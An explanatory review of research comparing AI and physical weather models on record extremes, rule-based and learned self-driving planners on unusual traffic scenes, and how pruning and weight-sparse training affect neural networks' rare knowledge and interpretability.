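A test that includes only extreme outcomes rewards forecasts that tend to be too hot, because it leaves out their false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. For example, forecasting 43 °C every day is useless as a warning, but it looks perfect when tested only on the days when a record falls.

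Selecting cases by outcome can also produce errors that grow with the margin by which the record is broken. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) illustrate their scoring method with a record of 40 °C and a bell-curve forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Suppose this forecast gives exactly the right probabilities. On days that break the record, the temperature exceeds the forecast mean by 0.3 °C on average. On days that break it by at least 1, 2 and 3 °C, the average excess is 0.8, 1.5 and 2.4 °C. This is close to the straight line that Zhang's team found, even though this forecast has no cap and its probabilities are correct. Real tests pool many different forecasts, so the exact shape will vary.

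The argument explains why the networks underpredicted records, but not fully why HRES did better. In the table, a random draw from the possible outcomes falls short on record days by the same average amount as the mean, so HRES would have no advantage there if it were only a random draw. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES was above the average of the physical ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time. HRES therefore either had information that the ensemble lacked, perhaps because of its finer grid, or tended to predict higher temperatures.

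Zhang's team knew about both problems. They noted that their networks forecast the mean, and they repeated the comparison on cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast a record. HRES still had the smaller error. They also expected newer networks that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with records, because these learn from the same historical data. Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (June 2026) that Zhang and Engelke were testing this.

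### Probabilistic forecasts of the heat of 2022

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each outcome instead of a single value. The IFS ensemble does this by running the physical model 50 times with slightly different starting conditions. Each run is called a member, and if ten of the 50 members exceed the record, the forecast chance of a record is 20%. Some newer networks also produce ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google, WeatherNext2 (64 members) and WeatherGen (56 members), on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead.

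They scored the chance of a record with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast chance and the result, where a record counts as 1 and no record as 0. Lower scores are better. In the example above, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0% and 0.80 for a forecast of 100%. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their true estimate, provided the average includes the days without a record.

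The table gives the main results. The last row shows the physical ensemble after a simple statistical correction, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread separately for each place and lead time. The researchers fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Forecast | Records above every member | Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 39–45% | Baseline |
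| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% better |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% better |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% better |

Often, no member of the physical ensemble forecast a temperature as high as the observed record. For noon on 19 July 2022 in London, every member was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the two networks gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the networks at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

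The first column of results should be given less weight than the second because it covers only days when a record fell, and so has the weakness that Wessel's team criticise. The corrected ensemble did best in that column partly because it forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The Brier score penalises these false alarms, and on that score WeatherNext2 was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble. WeatherNext2 also forecast close to the right number of records, whereas the uncorrected ensemble forecast only about two-thirds of the actual number.

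The correction is easy to check because it is a short formula with a few fitted numbers for each place and lead time. It closed more than half of the gap in Brier score between the physical model and the network. Much of the physical model's error in forecasting records was therefore systematic, and forecasters could measure it in earlier years and remove it.

These results cover only temperature near the ground in one year. They don't show how the same networks would perform on record rain or in a year with different heatwaves.

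### Which temperature counts as the truth

No thermometer measures the average temperature of a grid cell, so both teams scored forecasts against reconstructions. Wessel's team used the starting state of each HRES forecast. For 2022, these starting states contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

The choice of reference data affected the result. When scored against ERA5, the physical ensemble had a better Brier score than both networks for records at midnight UTC three days ahead, though the networks still did better at noon. The pattern was reversed for an earlier network trained only on ERA5, which in 2020 beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the HRES starting states. Learned models evidently pick up local quirks of their training data.

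Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both reconstructions use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physical ensemble's three days ahead, at midnight UTC, and 19% better three and a half days ahead, at noon UTC. On this evidence, the networks are better at forecasting local record heat, although 50–52% of station records were still above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one.

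The choice of reference data matters for the original study too. In its main comparison, Zhang's team scored the networks against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own starting states, which were slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the heat and cold records selected from ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same data. Two days ahead, all three networks had lower errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when every model was scored against HRES's starting states. On record winds, HRES had the lower error with either dataset.

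### Cold, wind and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four learned ensembles on the heat, cold and wind of 2022. They used a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size, averaged over all cases. With ERA5 as the reference, the learned ensembles beat the physical ensemble two days ahead by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, their advantage fell to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

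The results for wind were less favourable to the neural networks. Two days ahead, three of the networks were 16% to 19% better than the physical ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of an older design, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, only one of the four was still better than the ensemble for winds far above the record.

For heat, the networks' advantage grew the further temperatures rose above the old record. At two local standard deviations above it (based on the year-to-year variation in the month's highest temperature), the networks were 55% to 62% better two days ahead. This is weak evidence against the soft cap, because only 28 cases were that extreme and nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. On the 28 cases, three of the four networks did worse than the physical ensemble.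 Forecasters could reasonably disagree about which approach is better, depending on whether they worry more about false alarms or missed disasters.

### Measuring failure in rare conditions

A fair test of rare conditions fixes the threshold in advance and includes false alarms, where a model predicted an extreme that did not occur. The error on extremes that did occur is still worth reporting, but ranking two models also requires counting their false alarms. The same caution applies to the river tests because they grouped floods by observed size, and even an ideal mean forecast would show some of the underprediction they found.

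A record temperature in one place is also an uncertain test of whether a model can extrapolate, because global training data may include similar temperatures from elsewhere. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because the rain resembled past extremes in other regions. A more direct test, suggested by Wessel and colleagues, would be to remove extreme events from the training data everywhere and retrain the network.

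All three studies also defined records for one quantity at a time. A hot day with strong wind can spread a wildfire without breaking the record for either, so these scores don't show whether the physical equations or the networks predict that combination better.

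## Unusual traffic: driving planners written as rules

A driving planner is the software that decides how a self-driving car moves. Several times a second, it takes in a map, a route, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and produces a path for the next few seconds. Unlike a weather forecast, which does not affect the weather, the car affects the traffic around it, and a poor path can put the car in a situation that a better planner would have avoided.

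Most of the tests below use nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The simulated car follows the planner's paths, so each decision affects the next. In the setting used here, other cars also react, for example by braking when the simulated car pulls in front of them.

### How a rule-based planner picks a path

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a simple rule-based planner. It follows the middle of the lane and adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed, which won a competition on nuPlan, builds on IDM. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe its steps:

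1. It searches the map for the lanes that lead to the destination.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It proposes 15 paths, which combine five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions: the middle of the lane, 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right.
4. It simulates how the car would move along each path.
5. It scores the paths and follows the best one, but brakes hard if it expects a collision within two seconds.

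Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score as a product:

score = collision × drivable area × minimum progress × (weighted sum of the other terms)

The first three factors penalise a path that hits something, leaves the road or hardly moves. The other terms include the time left before a possible collision, progress along the route, speed, direction and comfort. In this invented example, the car is behind a slow lorry. The weights are 5 for safety margin, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort, each divided by 12.

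| Target speed | Product of the first three factors | Safety margin | Progress | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% of the limit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20% of the limit | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |

PDM-Closed is a modular model whose terms interact, because a path gets no credit for good progress if it ends in a collision. An inspector can list every path it evaluated and see why each rejected path scored lower than the chosen one.

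A learned planner is usually a neural network trained to imitate recorded human drivers. It can produce paths that are not on a designer's list, so many researchers expected it to cope better with unusual scenes. But the network is opaque. Small errors can also build up as they carry the car away from the recorded situations. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a known weakness of imitation.

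### Adding obstacles to recorded scenes

PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) argued that most of these scenes require little more than following a lane. They searched the scenes for hard cases and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of these low scores were due to problems with the simulation, such as the car starting too close to an obstacle, and in eight more cases the simulated traffic drove dangerously. None of the 51 required the car to change lanes among vehicles that reacted to it.

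The researchers therefore built a benchmark called interPlan by altering recorded scenes. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, pedestrians stepping into the road, parked cars that partly block the lane, parked cars that the planner's car can pass only by using the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. Some of the simulated drivers do not give way until the planner's car is fully in their lane.

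The learned planners had trained only on unaltered recordings. Those recordings include lane changes and parked cars, so many of the test scenes are rare combinations of familiar elements. Crashed cars with overlapping outlines may never appear in the recordings, which would put the accident sites outside the training data.

A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle. In lane-change scenes, the score also depends on the share of required lane changes the car completes.

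| Planner | Kind | Ordinary scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with lane changes | Rule-based | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

The rule-based planners lost 44 to 50 points, but each still beat every learned planner. Even DTPP, one of the two best learned planners, relies partly on rules, because a rule-based generator produces the paths that it learns to score.

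The scoring helped the rule-based planners. PDM-Closed never reached the correct lane in the 30 lane-change scenes, but it scored 62 on them for driving safely in the wrong lane. Those scenes accounted for more than half of its total score. On the other 50 scenes, where the car had to deal with an obstacle or a pedestrian, PDM-Closed still led with an average of 30, but plain IDM, the simplest rule-based planner, averaged 13, below the two best learned planners, PDM-Open (23) and DTPP (18).

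*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a newer test, found similar results. It scored planners from 0 to 1 on scenes likely to end in a collision. PDM-Closed scored 0.644, and a version with learned adjustments scored 0.651. The learned planner PLUTO scored 0.616, but the other learned planners scored 0.380 or less. Several of them made more progress than PDM-Closed but drove much less safely.

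### Failures that a reader could predict

Most of PDM-Closed's failures on interPlan follow from the third step in the list above. Every path stays within 1 m of the middle of the lane, so the planner can get past a car that juts into the lane (74 points) but usually not one that blocks it (9 points). It scored zero at accident sites. It also chooses its lanes only once, at the start of the drive. Ghosh's team point to a to-do comment in the public code about finding more conditions for replanning.

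Anyone who read the rules could have predicted these failures before a test. The result for pedestrians was harder to foresee, and it surprised Hallgarten and his co-authors even though all the rules were readable. PDM-Closed scored 48 there and plain IDM scored 66, although PDM-Closed uses IDM to set its speeds. The researchers traced the difference to how far PDM-Closed looks ahead when it compares paths, which is two seconds. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that two-second range. In another, the car swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

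Inspectors can also examine the paths a learned planner proposes, one scene at a time. Distelzweig and his co-authors plotted 15 proposed paths from each of several learned planners in a scene that required consecutive lane changes, and none of the paths included one. The team also gave some learned planners the true future movements of nearby road users, but their driving did not improve. These planners evidently needed better paths to choose from more than better forecasts.

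### Adding the missing abilities

Giving a rule-based planner more abilities raised its score substantially, which suggests that readable rules were not themselves the obstacle. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this change with SPDM, which keeps PDM-Closed's way of choosing among scored proposals but adds smooth paths into the other lanes of the route. *Driving is a Game* (2025) explains that SPDM still has no paths into oncoming lanes. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPDM scores 63.7 on the 80 interPlan scenes, which is about 50% more than PDM-Closed.

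In March 2026, Ghosh and colleagues went further with a rule-based planner called RAD. It makes five main changes to PDM-Closed:

- It searches the map again at every step, so its paths start from where the car actually is.
- It proposes paths along neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones.
- It adds manoeuvres such as swerves, taken from groups of similar paths in recorded human driving.
- It favours paths that end closer to the destination.
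- It reduces the penalties for leaving the permitted area or driving against traffic when something blocks the way.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan, which Ghosh's team describe as nearly double the previous best for a rule-based planner. The score is 71% higher than PDM-Closed's, but their comparison leaves out SPDM, which had already achieved most of that gain. On ordinary scenes, RAD scored 92.3 and PDM-Closed scored 92.1.

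The last change on the list is an interaction that the designers wrote by hand. In RAD, the penalty for driving against traffic depends on whether the lane ahead is blocked, while in PDM-Closed it does not. On a separate set of altered scenes, the preference for paths towards the destination raised RAD's score from 84.3 to 90.2, and the change to the penalty then raised it to 93.0. Those scenes were evidently easier than the main 80, so the gains on the main 80 may have been different. The team measured the separate effect of lane changes only on ordinary scenes, where it was about 0.1 points.

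Adding lane changes to IDM did not raise its total score. The modified planner reached the right lane in 52% of the lane-change scenes but had collisions in 20% of them. Unlike SPDM and RAD, it did not simulate and compare several paths before moving.

RAD's designers also knew what interPlan contained. Their result is good evidence that missing abilities caused the known failures, but weaker evidence about situations no designer has thought of. A rule for relaxing other rules is also risky, because a planner could mistake a queue of traffic for a blockage and pull out.

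### How much a learned part adds

Hybrid planners provide another test. If rules cannot express what unusual scenes require, adding a learned part should help a lot even when the rules are good. Published interPlan scores are available for three hybrids, covering each part alone and both together.

| Hybrid | Rule-based part alone | Learned part alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAH-Drive (2025) | 40 | 62 | 64 |
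| RAD-LAD (March 2026) | 72 | 40 | 74 |
| Mosaic (April 2026) | 42.7 | 44.1 | 54.1 |

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with a learned planner, a diffusion model that produces paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. It simulates and scores both planners' paths in the same way. If only one planner's best path scores poorly, the system uses the other planner. If both score poorly, it uses the learned planner to try to escape the situation. If neither does, it relies on a running record of how well each planner has scored, and it returns to PDM-Closed after that planner has scored well several times in a row. The learned planner drove for 6.7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43% in one overtaking scene.

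The learned part raised the score by 24 points, mainly in scenes that PDM-Closed could not handle. The rules alone scored 9 for overtaking and 18 for construction zones, while the hybrid scored 78 and 72. The learned part was not fully opaque in operation, because the hybrid used stated criteria, such as collision and progress, to select the best of the learned part's paths.

RAD-LAD combines RAD with LAD, a planner based on a small language model. LAD can print a short reason for its path, but it doesn't have to, and its network is opaque either way. RAD-LAD adds LAD's path to the proposals and picks one using a rule-based score. Its 2-point advantage over RAD equals one or two of the 80 scenes going from complete failure to complete success. Published scores for PDM-Closed on these scenes vary by more than that, from 40 to 42.7, depending on the team and on small changes to the program.

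The learned part therefore added a lot to rules that could not change lanes but almost nothing measurable to rules that could. This supports the view that missing abilities, rather than readability, caused most of PDM-Closed's failures. However, LAD alone scored only 40, while SAH-Drive's learned part scored 62, so a stronger learned planner might add more to RAD. Ghosh's team argue that LAD contributes most where traffic is ambiguous, but a difference of 2 points is too small to show this.

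Mosaic also combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner that already includes some rule-based selection. At every step, Mosaic rejects any path that it expects to end in a collision and takes the highest-scoring path that remains. At accident sites, each planner scored zero alone, but together they scored 29.8. Switching between two limited planners can apparently get the car past an obstacle that stops each of them. An inspector can trace which path Mosaic chose at each step and why, but not how the learned planner produced its paths.

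### Learned planners with more practice

Learned planners may also have lacked some skills because ordinary recordings contain few unusual scenes to imitate. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues reported results for SHRED, a planner that learned without any recorded driving. Simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists started with random behaviour and learned together by pursuing their own goals. SHRED scored 67.5 on the 80 interPlan scenes, more than SPDM and not far below RAD. Another version, trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 54.2. The opaque planner thus did much better when its training included more of the interactions that the test required.

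Training against difficult drivers has helped less so far. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a learned planner in simulated traffic where one or two other drivers tried to cause trouble. Its score on the smaller interPlan set rose from 41.0 to 45.9.

SHRED's lead over PDM-Closed depends on which interPlan scenes are used. It leads by about 25 points on the 80 scenes, but on the full set of 335, Nie and colleagues measured 70.1 for SHRED and 69.6 for PDM-Closed. Ghosh's team do not specify which set they used, but their score of 42 for PDM-Closed matches its score on the smaller set.

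### What the simulator leaves out

Some features of nuPlan favour rule-based planners. PDM-Closed scores its paths with nearly the same terms the benchmark uses to score the drive, while an imitation-trained planner learns to copy human drivers. The simulated cars also follow IDM, a simple and predictable rule. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic traffic and found that rule-based planners lost any advantage the simpler traffic had given them.

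Learned planners can also lose points after they have chosen a path. nuPlan uses a fixed controller to turn each path into steering and acceleration. When Ghosh's team replaced it with a better one, LAD's score on ordinary scenes rose from 78.4 to 82.5, with no change to the planner.

Even a perfect planner might not score 100. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions that the simulator counted as Mosaic's fault in 1,118 ordinary scenes. Ten were unavoidable, because the car started in or just before a collision or because the recordings contained false or unstable detections. interPlan also has no human score to compare planners with. Replaying the original human driving scores only 14.8 because the drivers were responding to scenes without the added obstacles.

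### Modular and end-to-end systems

All these planners suit modular driving systems, in which one part detects objects and passes their positions to the planner. This makes the system easier to check, because an inspector can compare the list of objects with the camera images and tell whether an error came from a missed object or a badly chosen path. But the planner cannot use anything the list omits. At interPlan's accident sites, the planner receives overlapping outlines and has to infer that the cars have crashed, although a camera would show the damage.

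An end-to-end system learns to produce a path directly from camera images or other sensor data, so it could use such details. interPlan provides maps and lists of objects instead of images, so it cannot test whether an end-to-end system does better in unusual traffic. Ghosh's team note that researchers typically test end-to-end planners based on language models by comparing the planned path with a human driver's, without letting the car follow the planned path. How closely the two paths match does not reliably predict how well a planner drives, even in ordinary traffic.

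## Neural networks trained with few connections

The learned driving planners are hard to inspect partly because ordinary neural networks have so many connections. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost no weight is zero, so each neuron's output depends slightly on nearly every neuron in the layer before it. Setting most weights to zero leaves far fewer connections to trace, but it may leave too few to store knowledge that the network rarely needs.

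### Two reasons to remove connections

Pruning deletes weights from a network, usually those with the smallest effect, either after training or gradually during it. It is meant to reduce the memory and computation a network needs, not to make the network easier to understand. A language model with 8 billion weights still has 4 billion after half are removed, which is too many for a person to read. Pruned networks are therefore still opaque, although experiments on them can show how removing connections affects rare cases.

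Weight-sparse training is meant to make a network easier to understand. It keeps only the largest weights throughout training, so the network has to learn its task with few connections. Researchers then look for circuits, which are small sets of parts that each carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists weight-sparse training among the methods that make a network interpretable by design.

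### What pruned image networks got wrong

The best-known warning about pruning came from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained image classifiers on three collections of photographs and removed 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights during training. At each level they trained 30 networks from different random starting points and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes and 50,000 test images.

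| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. An image counts as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy by less than one point but affected 170 classes. Some classes gained accuracy, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

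The figures for light pruning are weak evidence. The researchers used a 5% significance level, at which about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Just rounding the weights to 16 bits, a tiny change that left accuracy at 76.65%, produced 2,019 affected images, more than removing 30% of the weights did. Many of the affected images at the lower pruning levels therefore probably reflect chance differences between training runs, though chance cannot explain the figures at 90% pruning.

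Even unpruned networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. The affected images more often required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44%, compared with 9% of the others). They were also more likely to show several objects (59% compared with 40%) and to have an official label that was wrong or could not be confirmed from the image (20% compared with 9%). Some of the apparent harm is therefore disagreement about doubtful labels, and an image can be hard to classify without being rare.

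A test on damaged photographs gives clearer evidence. It compared pruned and unpruned networks on the same images after adding noise, blur, fog and other defects. With 90% of its weights removed, the pruned network's accuracy was 40% lower than the unpruned network's on images with one kind of grainy noise, and 8% lower on images with altered brightness. On clean photographs it was about 5% lower. The unpruned network's advantage in unfamiliar conditions was thus larger than the ordinary test showed.

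### Pruned language models and rare knowledge

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test on text, with 9,840 training runs. They pruned the early language model BERT and an older kind of network on four classification tasks. The texts affected by pruning were longer and used harder words. Each class's share of these texts was roughly proportional to its size, except for the most frequent classes. On these tasks, the difficulty of the text seems to have mattered more than the rarity of its class.

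*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) measured rare knowledge directly. It applied 11 methods of pruning and rounding to three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights, asked them about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and calculated how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Under one common form of pruning, which deletes half of the weights in every small group, the models kept 23 to 40 percentage points more of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on all the questions together. For example, if overall accuracy fell to 50% of its original level, accuracy on obscure subjects would fall to between 73% and 90% of its original level.

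This is the opposite of what we would expect if pruning removed rare knowledge first. But the models knew much less about obscure subjects before pruning, and some of their correct answers may have been easy guesses that pruning did not affect. On a second set of questions, the order of losses was less consistent.

Wu and colleagues also found that even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, a problem that average accuracy does not show. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in these wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

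Results for languages look more like the expected pattern. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the weights of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, and asked it questions in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili, which probably makes up far less of the training text.

The pruned network still held much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer both freely and from a list of options, the pruned model could answer 39% only from the list, compared with 12% in English. The share was also high in Arabic (35%) and Russian (34%), so a shortage of training text may not be the whole explanation. When the pruned model could answer only from the list, the first word or word fragment of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among its choices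 instead of first. Putting one sample question and answer in the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. A developer who tested the pruned model only with multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage.

Pruning can also remove a narrow ability that developers don't want models to have. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that deleting redundant attention heads, the parts that carry information between positions in a text, made language models repeat fewer memorised passages word for word. The models largely kept their general language ability.

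### Training a network to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models. Each training step went as follows:

1. They updated every weight in the usual way.
2. In each table of weights, they kept the largest values, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
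3. During the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept.

In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task well with every other part held at its average activity over the training text.

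They compared a sparse network with a dense one that had the same average loss. Loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the next token, which is a word or a piece of code. At any given accuracy on the tasks, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense network's.

One of these circuits has nine connections and determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to select the matching closing mark. The researchers also removed each circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the tasks became much worse.

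Among networks of the same size, those with fewer non-zero weights had simpler circuits but a higher average loss. Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits simpler and lowered the loss, because there were more possible connections to choose from during training. However, the team could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

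Sparse networks also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, partly because AI chips multiply full tables of numbers efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such networks will ever match the leading models. They also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with simple formulas that translate between the two. When they altered the part of the sparse network that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network, the dense network became more likely to use the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

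### A failure that the circuit revealed

Another circuit predicts how many square brackets should close a list in Python. A simple list needs one closing bracket, and the end of a list inside another list needs two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

The circuit averages open brackets over the tokens instead of counting them, so a long nested list can look like a simple one. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete network, which closed long nested lists with too few brackets. They also made the network close a simple list with too many brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it.

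Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on unusually long lists, but only the checkable network had a circuit simple enough for researchers to foresee the failure. The example is favourable, since the team picked three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand. Each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### Equal average loss and rare text

The 16-fold difference comes from comparing networks with the same average loss, which can still differ on rare text. For example, if 1% of tokens are rare, a dense network with a loss of 1.00 on common tokens and 5.00 on rare ones has the same average loss, 1.04, as a sparse network with losses of 0.98 and 6.98. But when the correct token is rare, the sparse network gives it only about a seventh of the probability that the dense network does, because each extra unit of loss divides the probability by about 2.7.

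The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared losses on individual tokens and found that tokens hard for dense networks were mostly hard for sparse ones too. The losses of dense and sparse networks correlated about as strongly as those of two dense networks trained from different starting points. This makes it less likely that sparse networks fail on a completely different set of tokens, but it does not show how badly they fail on the hard ones. In the invented example, the two networks' losses are perfectly correlated even though the sparse network is much worse on rare tokens.

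It is therefore an open question whether sparse networks lose more accuracy than dense ones on rare text. Researchers could test this by grouping test tokens by how often similar text occurs in the training data, then comparing sparse and dense networks within each group. With the existing networks, this test would cover only a narrow range of text, because they were trained only on Python code that other language models had generated, and more than a quarter of that code was deliberately simple and repetitive.

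### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has one describable use across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

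To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test required a rule to work reliably on ten samples of text that the language model had not used to write the rule.

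| Network | Training text | Weights with a rule that passed on the original text | Weights with a rule that passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | Short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | Short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | General text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude zero weights. The two networks that the researcher Jacob Drori trained give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of explainable weights was about six times as large in the sparse one as in the other. Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse network had no rule that passed the strictest test.

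A rule can also pass the test while leaving up to a quarter of a weight's total effect unexplained, and the unexplained part could matter in rare conditions. If a weight has one frequent use and one rare use, the rare use may contribute so little to the total that the rule omits it.

### When one part backs up another

Tests that remove one part at a time can mislead when parts interact. Suppose either part A or part B is enough for the network to produce the right answer, and a right answer scores 10.

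| Part A | Part B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 10 |
| Removed | Working | 10 |
| Working | Removed | 10 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Removing both eliminates all 10 points. The second difference is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10, so the entire effect is an interaction. If an inspector instead starts with both parts removed and restores A, then A appears to account for all 10 points.

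*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem affects activation patching, a standard way to find circuits. Researchers run a network on two prompts, copy the activity of one part from one run into the other, and measure how the answer changes. The paper proves that copying in one direction gives the part's own effect, while copying in the other gives that effect plus an interaction with the rest of the network, which is again a second difference.

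They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Restoring one attention head in a run with unrelated names raised the score for the right name by 2.575. Removing the same head from a normal run lowered the score by only 0.294, because other parts made up for most of the loss. Its interaction was therefore −2.281. Another head behaved like part B in the example. Removing it from the intact network lowered the score by 0.05, but removing it after the main heads were gone lowered the score by 0.31.

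Restoring parts instead of removing them does not solve the problem. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, and later heads use this information. Restoring one of these earlier heads alone has almost no effect, so it looks unimportant even though the full circuit needs it.

Interactions also complicate tests of whole circuits. Removing the 26 heads in the known GPT-2 circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped when the circuit was working and pushed the answer towards the wrong name when it was not.

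These results come from dense networks. In the sparse ones, Gao and colleagues reduced the risk by checking that each circuit could do its task and that the network did badly without it. With a full backup outside the circuit, the network would still have done well in the second check. But both checks use ordinary examples of the task. A part that takes over only in very long programs, for example, has almost no effect on those examples, so the search for the smallest circuit will drop it. The circuit would then describe common cases correctly but omit the mechanism for rare ones.

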